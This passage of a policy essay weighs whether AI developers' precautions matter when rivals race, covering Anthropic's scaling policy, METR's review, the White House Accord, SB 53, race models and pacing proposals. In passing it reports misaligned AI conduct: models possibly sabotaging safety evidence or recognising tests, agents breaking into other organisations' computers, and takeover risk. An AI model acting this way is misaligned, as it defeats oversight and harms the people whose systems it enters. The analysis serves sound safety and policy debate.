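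Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve such reports and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays a major role in a report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve it. This makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually. But the rule treats misuse and misalignment alike, even though the argument is much weaker for misalignment.

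An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will match its precautions to its competitors' position. Its two promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The appendix covers three situations:

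- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All relevant competitors are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall precautions. It will delay as needed to do so.
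- **A competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments promises a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that people who raise the China objection have in mind. Anthropic says it remains free to hold back a model in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" a pause, but it does not promise one. This gap is fairly easy to defend for dangers from misuse, but for misalignment the defence depends on how much the careless competitor would gain from the delay.

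The gap may already matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on current ones. In its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a company can expect future models to meet a threshold that its latest model has not met.

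If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, whether it must delay depends on its competitors. It would struggle to produce clear evidence that OpenAI and Google will not soon have one too. It would also struggle to show that every such competitor can make a strong safety argument, especially after the incidents of 2026. So neither of Anthropic's promises to delay seems to apply.

Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause seems to go further than the appendix requires. It shows that a company can restrain itself without waiting for its rivals, but the company can also end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking a promise.

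A pause in general release also doesn't by itself stop the company from using new models internally. According to Anthropic's policy, dangerous sabotage in the near term is most likely to happen during internal use, since a misaligned model could interfere with the evidence people use to judge its safety.

### Commitments that do not depend on rivals

The easiest of Anthropic's unconditional commitments to check is its commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if it thinks its own marginal contribution is limited. Readers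 can therefore learn that a model is dangerous even if Anthropic thinks a rival's model is just as dangerous.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses risk without a competitor clause. Its section on misalignment centres on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that hidden, severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. The claims concern Anthropic's own models, monitoring and analysis, so a rival's carelessness would not make any of them more likely to be true. The company also acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if its models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

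Outsiders can criticise a published report, but they need access to the evidence to judge whether it is right. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

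The first results include a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic filed its statement that it had met the threshold for automated research, though on different grounds.

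Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it removed the material to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

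Competition can thus weaken even an unconditional commitment. Anthropic promises to publish its reports whatever rivals do, but it withholds evidence because of them, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. That is better than trusting only the company, and publishing the missing research details could help less careful developers, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning.

The policy has some safeguards against Anthropic choosing convenient evidence or reviewers. Outside review is required when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The reviewers must be approved by the Trust, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and assess whether the omissions are justified. At least 200 employees receive each full report. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic does not impose agreements that would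 stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals against which it grades itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February it set a goal of building an internal method for getting round its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Readers can check the date and the stated standard, but Anthropic itself judged whether the method met that standard. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it can change them.

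### The White House Accord

Outside evaluation no longer depends on one company's policy alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

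1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

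None of these layers depends on what Chinese developers do, even though Trump opposed a slowdown on the grounds that America was in a contest with China. The accord suggests that even people who take that contest seriously may accept precautions that do not obviously threaten America's lead.

But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the whole enterprise. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, outsiders can more easily check whether a company has named an auditor and set up a board committee than whether either does its job. An auditor may also confirm that a control works as designed but miss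 a danger that its designers did not anticipate.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union now legally require some of these precautions. Both treat loss of control as a separate danger, and California's law comes closer than most company policies to making the distinction the argument requires.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction or evading the control of the model's developer or user.

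The law excludes risks from information that a model gives out if the public can already get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots like Claude and GPT. A company can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same dangerous information, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't apply to the risk that a model escapes.

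The definition matters because large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, which helps with dangers that customers never see. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

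SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk, so a company that followed a competitor clause in its framework could still be complying with its own rules, though outsiders could at least read the clause. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it could miss a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines catastrophic risk without a fixed number of deaths or dollars.

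The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. It names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks from their model acceptable, which is a stronger requirement than publishing a policy and following it.

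The code is less clear about comparisons with rivals. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. They could not tell whether the code also allows such comparisons for safety measures, such as training a model to behave well and monitoring what it does.

As with Google DeepMind's framework, the comparison is reasonable for theft but would be a poor reason to stop monitoring a misaligned model.

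## Does holding a system back only give a less careful rival its place?

Anthropic's policy does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, because the company fears that developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The earlier calculations ignored this danger by assuming that rivals behave the same way whatever one developer does. But when a developer holds a system back, users, money or the technical lead may move to a rival. If this makes the rival's systems more dangerous, the total risk could rise even though the developer has removed a danger of its own.

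When a careful developer withholds a model, customers may buy a rival's instead, and the rival can spend the income on chips and staff. Investors and ambitious researchers may move to the rival too. The careful developer may also find useful safety research harder, if that research needs the most advanced models, and politicians may pay less attention to the company once it no longer leads.

An American AI company's closest competitors are other American companies, although American politicians usually treat China as the rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Anthropic withholds a model, most of its customers will probably go to OpenAI or Google, so the result depends mainly on how much extra danger those two companies create.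 Chinese developers would benefit most only if something slowed all the American companies at once, such as a government order.

### The break-even point

Suppose again that the developer's system has a probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, that a rival's system has a probability q, and that the two are independent. If the developer withholds its system and the rival's risk rises by d as a result, the total risk changes from p + q − pq to q + d. Withholding the system therefore lowers the total risk only if:

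p(1 − q) > d

If the developer's risk p is 5 per cent and the rival's risk q is 10 per cent, holding the system back reduces the overall risk only if the rival's risk rises by less than 4.5 percentage points. If the developer keeps the system but cuts its risk from 5 to 1 per cent, the limit is about 3.6 points, because some of the developer's risk remains.

The table applies this to different decisions. All the figures are invented, including the rises in the rival's risk.

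| Decision | Developer's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Make the system safer without delay | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | −3.6 |
| Make it safer, with a short delay | 1% | 10.5% | 11.4% | −3.1 |
| Leave the race; the rival becomes a little more dangerous | 0% | 12% | 12% | −2.5 |
| Leave the race; the rival becomes much more dangerous | 0% | 16% | 16% | +1.5 |

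Safety work that causes no delay gives a less careful rival almost no advantage, so the objection that the rival will take the developer's place barely applies to it. A short delay would have to make the rival much more dangerous to cancel out the delay's safety benefit. Leaving the race altogether could reduce or increase the overall risk.

The case for leaving also gets weaker as a developer gets better at safety. Once the developer has cut its own risk to 1 per cent, withdrawing removes less than one more percentage point of risk, and a small rise in the rival's risk would outweigh that. This supports a company's decision to stay in the race only if the company really is careful. Every company can believe that it is, and after the incidents of 2026 none of them can be sure how large its own risk is.

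The size of d is hard to know, but one way to think about it is to ask who would do the withheld system's work. Suppose a rival picks up half of that work and its system is twice as dangerous when doing it. The rival then adds as much danger as the developer removes. If the rival's share or its relative danger is lower, and the other is unchanged, withholding still helps.

This comparison works better for harms that grow with the number of users than for loss of control. If a company already runs a dangerous model internally, doubling its customers does not make it twice as dangerous. The extra income matters mainly because it could pay for a more capable model sooner, and that effect is slower and less certain than a customer switching chatbots.

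The condition counts only the risk of losing control, but many people who raise the China objection fear that China would dominate other countries with AI that it does control. They can add that risk to the right-hand side. If a delay raises the chance of Chinese dominance by 5 points, and someone considers that half as bad as a permanent loss of control, it counts as another 2.5 points. In the example with a limit of 4.5 points, the delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the rival's own risk by less than 2 points.

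### Karnofsky's case against pausing alone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, explained in February 2026 why he opposed a commitment to pause unilaterally. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models against government-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or limiting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think this would make the world safer unless other developers did the same.

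A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed others into acting. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because he expected a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. Anthropic had already been in a similar position. It tightened its protections as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later, after considerable research, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. Karnofsky thought a company that paused in such a period would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire.

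He also thought the old commitment made Anthropic's assessments less honest. If the company has to stop work when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, employees are under great pressure to find that it has not. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he said he had felt the pressure himself.

These arguments are stronger reasons not to promise a pause than never to pause. Uncertainty about a model's danger makes a pause less effective as a warning to others, but the pause still removes the same risk. If a system has a one-in-four chance of carrying a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and is otherwise harmless, its overall risk is 5 per cent. Withholding it removes that 5 per cent whether or not the company convinces anybody else. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, though he doubts that anyone can define them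 well enough in advance to commit to it. He also gives no estimate of how much more dangerous rivals would become, so his argument does not show that d is above the limit.

Karnofsky also denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. If developers were in this position, a company that abandoned its promise to pause might destroy a chance of cooperation. Karnofsky replies that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity.

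That observation does not show that the game differs from a prisoner's dilemma, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of the other's restraint. He would have to show that these companies would refuse even a pause that everyone joined. He does consider such a pause implausible. Since then, however, the heads of some rival companies have spoken in favour of going slower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who joined Amodei in calling for it. Such statements are easy to make, but one would expect the opposite from leaders who would reject any joint restraint.

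Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had cancelled a release over safety concerns and Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither company stopped developing AI, so he may still be right about long pauses. But companies have been more willing to delay a product than he seemed to expect.

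Another of his arguments for staying ahead is that the leader of a race is the most credible person to offer a draw. Anthropic takes a similar view in a pair of scenarios for 2028. It thinks it would be most likely to engage successfully with China on safety if America kept its advantage in computing power. This is plausible, but a leader can use the same argument at every stage to put off making the offer.

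### How a race affects everyone's precautions

Economic models can show why competitors cut precautions. In a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described several teams racing to build the first transformative AI system. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so taking more care slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its system is safe equals its chosen safety level, so a level of 0.6 leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

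A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't care which team wins safely.

Suppose capability can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each of the n teams then chooses a safety level of 1/(ne) or 1, whichever is lower. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, and a further column shows the chance when teams know their capabilities.

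| Number of teams | Half enmity (e = 0.5), capabilities unknown | Full enmity (e = 1), capabilities unknown | Full enmity, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, because each has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Doubling enmity cuts each team's safety level as much as doubling the number of teams. Two teams with an enmity of one half take full precautions.

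More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. When every team's capability is known to all and enmity is complete, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is 0.1 ahead and chooses a safety level above 0.1, the team behind can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Evenly matched teams therefore take almost none. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead follows a similar logic.

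The displacement objection applies most fully in this model, because only the winner's system matters, whereas the earlier formula added up the risks from every developer's system. A team that takes full precautions while its rivals take few will usually lose the race, and its precautions then do nothing to reduce the risk.

But in the model, teams neglect safety only because they are racing, so when one withdraws, the others become more careful. If one of two teams withdraws, the other has no one left to beat, so it takes full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If one of five fully hostile teams that do not know their capabilities withdraws, the chance falls from 80 to 75 per cent. The displacement objection assumes that rivals are careless for other reasons, such as not believing in the danger. Chinese developers that cut corners to catch up with the Americans might become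 more careful if the Americans slowed down, but developers that think loss of control is science fiction would not.

Real competition differs from the model in ways that mostly make care more valuable. No single moment decides a winner, several companies' systems run at once, and a dangerous system can do harm even if it isn't the most advanced. Precautions also don't always slow a developer down. The model's warning about information applies to knowing who is ahead. It isn't a reason for companies to hide their safety practices, because the teams in the model can't see one another's precautions.

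### When racing defeats its own purpose

A government that cared only about its own country could still have good reason not to race. In their 2024 paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters of such a race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that both governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same beliefs make the race extremely dangerous.

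To benefit from winning an AI race against China, the United States would have to avoid three dangers. If China expected an American system to leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before completion. If the project survived, its builders would be rushing to finish a system they might not be able to control. If they did control it, a small group would hold enough power to threaten American democracy.

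Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer joint restraint even to racing and winning, but races because it does not trust the other. Like Karnofsky, they reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, but they are far more hopeful, because assurance about what the other side is doing could be enough to stop it.

Whether a country should race depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose it values its own safe victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If it is careful, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and either winner has a 95 per cent chance of keeping control of its system. If it races, its chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, but either winner's chance of keeping control falls to 70 per cent. A country that values a rival's safe victory at 0.4 should be careful, because care is worth 0.67 to it and racing 0.62. Racing is better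 only if the country values the rival's safe victory at less than about 0.25. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a country can strongly prefer to win and still do better by going slower.

This will not persuade someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. It is unclear which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, or why a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

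### What does safety work cost?

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten estimates the cost of safety laws such as California's SB 53 and the tests for dangerous abilities that go with them. From the budgets of two nonprofit testers, Alexander estimates that the tests cost about 0.1 per cent as much as training a leading model. People at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners are likely to ask for next.

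He estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, so losing 2 per cent of it would still let America train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best. He thinks the tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage increases in computing power add equal amounts of time to that lead, losing 2 per cent would shorten it by three to six days.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, objects that compliance slows a company more than its direct cost suggests. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but they slow the company by far more than 2.5 per cent because other staff have to wait for them. Talented young researchers may also avoid a company with a lot of compliance work. And rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation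 after the attacks of 2001.

These are reasonable objections, though the reply contains no measurement of the delay at an AI company. If the true slowdown were 10 per cent, five times Alexander's figure, the delay would be about two to four weeks by the same calculation, which could matter in a very close race. According to the reply, how much a delay matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly and the contest is close, every month matters, but if progress is gradual, even a six-month delay might be harmless.

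Both essays are about regulation, so neither directly estimates what a company loses by fixing its own models. Some of that work is part of making a good product. *Contra Scott* points out that users want a model that does what they ask, so a company would have to work on this even if nobody had heard of AI safety. But retraining a faulty model can take much longer than testing it, and neither essay estimates that delay.

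Alexander goes further and argues that safety rules might help America. Security measures that stop a model from copying itself out of a data centre also keep spies from copying it, and rules that track chips would make smuggling harder. Safety rules might also prevent a small accident that could lead a frightened government to impose much heavier restrictions. The reply accepts some of this but says that companies already protect models worth billions, and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on stolen weights.

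### What does a delay cost?

A delay long enough to matter for safety could use up a lead of a few months. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). By this measure, the American industry would lose its lead if it made no progress for three months while China continued at full speed.

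The measured gap is also much shorter than the one to two years that Alexander estimated from America's computing power. Either extra computing power gives a shorter lead than he thought, or Chinese developers have found another way to keep up.

Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks the few months' lead in research is the wrong thing to protect. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI, and argues that America can accept this slowdown because it has about nine times China's computing power. Earlier figures from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) imply a smaller advantage of about six to one, with 77 per cent of capacity in America and 12 per cent in China. The gap between individual companies can be wider. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year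 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, because some steps have to wait for others. If this relationship holds and the two companies' models are equally capable, an American company that halved the computing power it spends on research would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart.

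Computing power also determines how many AI systems a country can run. If China spent half its computing power on research and America spent the same absolute amount, America would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else, including defence. Parrack argues that America could use this surplus to run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

He also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. These delays can fairly be blamed on going too fast, but they show only that some care saves at least as much time as it takes. A company could avoid many such setbacks by isolating its tests properly, without slowing its research.

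Parrack considers three ways in which his argument might fail:

- China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.
- Export controls on chips might fail while America is going slowly.
- America might lose its lead by accident.

The possibility that companies will pool their computing power seriously weakens any argument based on national totals. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China needs only enough computing power for one laboratory to match the Americans. It estimated that China had enough chips for a training run on the scale of xAI's Memphis cluster of about 100,000 chips. If four Chinese companies of equal size pooled their computing power, they would have slightly more than an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them. The paper adds that a single leading model could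 need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continue, so pooling may become less effective.

Export controls on chips could easily matter more than pacing. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. The ratio would fall to about two if America sold China advanced chips directly. A 2 per cent cost for safety testing is trivial by comparison, so a politician who opposes safety rules because of China should be more opposed to selling it chips.

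American companies that slow down could lose their lead by accident, because nobody outside China knows what its developers are running internally. Published comparisons cover only released models, so a Chinese company could be ahead for some time before anyone noticed. A slowdown that the Americans could quickly reverse would be less risky than one that sent their researchers to other jobs.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

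The 93-day gap applies when both sides go as fast as they can. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a decision about slowing down depends on how the gap would change if America slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from America. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from American models.

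Suppose China is three months behind, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and America then halves its speed. If Chinese progress is entirely homegrown, China catches up in six months. If half of it comes from America, Chinese progress slows by a quarter, and catching up takes a year. If all of it comes from America, China never catches up. The strength of the displacement objection therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from America, which nobody has measured well.

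There is good evidence that some of rivals' progress comes from the leading models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra has estimated that the American lead would be at least twice as long without this practice, known as distillation. *America First*, an essay on Substack, cites a rough breakdown by the researcher Gavin Leech and concludes that coordinated pacing in America would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere as well, though it notes that Leech's confidence in his figures is uncertain.

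Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that one benefit of slowing American companies is that China would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They propose several ways the government could slow them, from a temporary halt on improving models to a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Such rules would bind every American company, so none could gain from another's restraint.

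China's dependence on America may not last. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have more reason to invest in their own research. *Contra Scott* notes that the Chinese government has often redirected huge sums towards opportunities it considers strategic, and that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence. Epoch AI adds that companies with little computing power try to compensate by using it more efficiently. A short American delay would therefore probably slow China more, for each month it lasts, than a long one.

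The effect of a delay also depends on what the company delays. It can withhold a new model from the public while still using it internally, as *America First* suggests when it points out that slower releases need not mean much slower progress. This gives rivals less to copy and preserves most of the company's technical lead, but it does the least to reduce misalignment risk, because a misaligned model can do damage from inside the company. To reduce that risk, the company would have to restrict its internal use of the model or slow the research that produces more capable ones, either of which would shrink its lead.

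Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing the research directly. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and companies would then move most of that power from improving models to serving customers and doing safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power used to improve models at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to agree on something more durable.

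In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on improving models before the cap. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's figures suggest, a company that adopted the 15 per cent cap alone would do research about half as fast as before. After a year it would be some six months behind American rivals that had started level with it, and those rivals would have gained customers, staff and influence. If every American company adopted the cap, they would stay level with one another. Each would do research at about 90 per cent of the speed of an uncapped Chinese counterpart, not counting any slowdown in China from having less to copy. After a year, their lead over Chinese companies would have shrunk by a little over a month.

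## How much risk remains if rivals deploy misaligned systems anyway?

If a developer cuts its own chance of causing a permanent loss of control to zero, the risk from everybody else remains. If a single rival has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk stays at 10 per cent however much more care the developer takes. Nine rivals at 5 per cent each would leave a total risk of 37 per cent, if their failures are independent.

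So one developer's care cannot make the world safe unless the risk from its rivals is already tolerable.

A developer that is already careful can often do more good by making its rivals safer than by making its own model even safer. If its own risk is 1 per cent and a rival's is 10 per cent, eliminating its own risk lowers the total by 0.9 percentage points, while halving the rival's risk lowers it by almost five.

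### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have the bleakest view of q. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*).

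Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons briefly on the book's website, in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that current techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Solving that problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, but here an error could kill everyone. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a reactor that scientists understood and safety manuals, though they neglected them. They conclude that it does not matter who builds superintelligence or how careful the builders say they are.

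If they are right, a developer cannot do much about p through better training or monitoring. It can only decline to build superintelligence, which they think achieves little while others continue. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, also on the book's website, they write that if OpenAI shut down, some other company or nation would destroy the world instead.

That conclusion depends on how sure one is that somebody else would go ahead. If every superintelligence would be fatal and there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody else builds one, a company that abandons its own plan lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. On their view of the present situation, one company's restraint would make almost no difference, but if a treaty had already stopped everyone else, the same decision would lower the chance of extinction by nearly 100 points.

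Yudkowsky and Soares want a long global ban on advanced AI development, which they call "the only real path forward". In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they add that countries would have to monitor and enforce it, by military force if necessary. The ban would also cover a careful international project. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* argues that such a project would still need a ban everywhere else to give it time, and that cooperation would not make researchers able to build AI safely, just as alchemists who work together are no better at making gold than one working alone.

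Even if Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is right, care is still worthwhile for weaker systems, such as the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Those incidents support their claim that developers cannot reliably control what models aim for. But models behaved very differently from one another in AISI's exercises, which suggests that developers can influence how present models behave. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that this is weak evidence about the first superintelligence, and nobody can check in advance whether they are right.

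Other people who worry about extinction are much less certain of it. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If the risk of extinction from rivals' systems were 10 per cent, one developer's precautions would keep nine tenths of their value.

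A lower estimate could still justify a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), asks how governments should respond even to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. But a lower estimate would make a treaty harder to keep. Yudkowsky and Soares expect countries to comply because nobody wants to commit suicide, but they concede that a reckless government might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hubinger's figure is much closer to those odds than to certain death.

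### Can the risk become very small?

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei writes that people can never reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest instead of arguing for it.

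Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

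Lifland takes Amodei to mean that a slowdown within America would be enough. He admits that Amodei does not say so, and infers it from how rarely the essay mentions other countries. This reading may be a little unfair, since coordination with China has been the third step of Amodei's plan since September.

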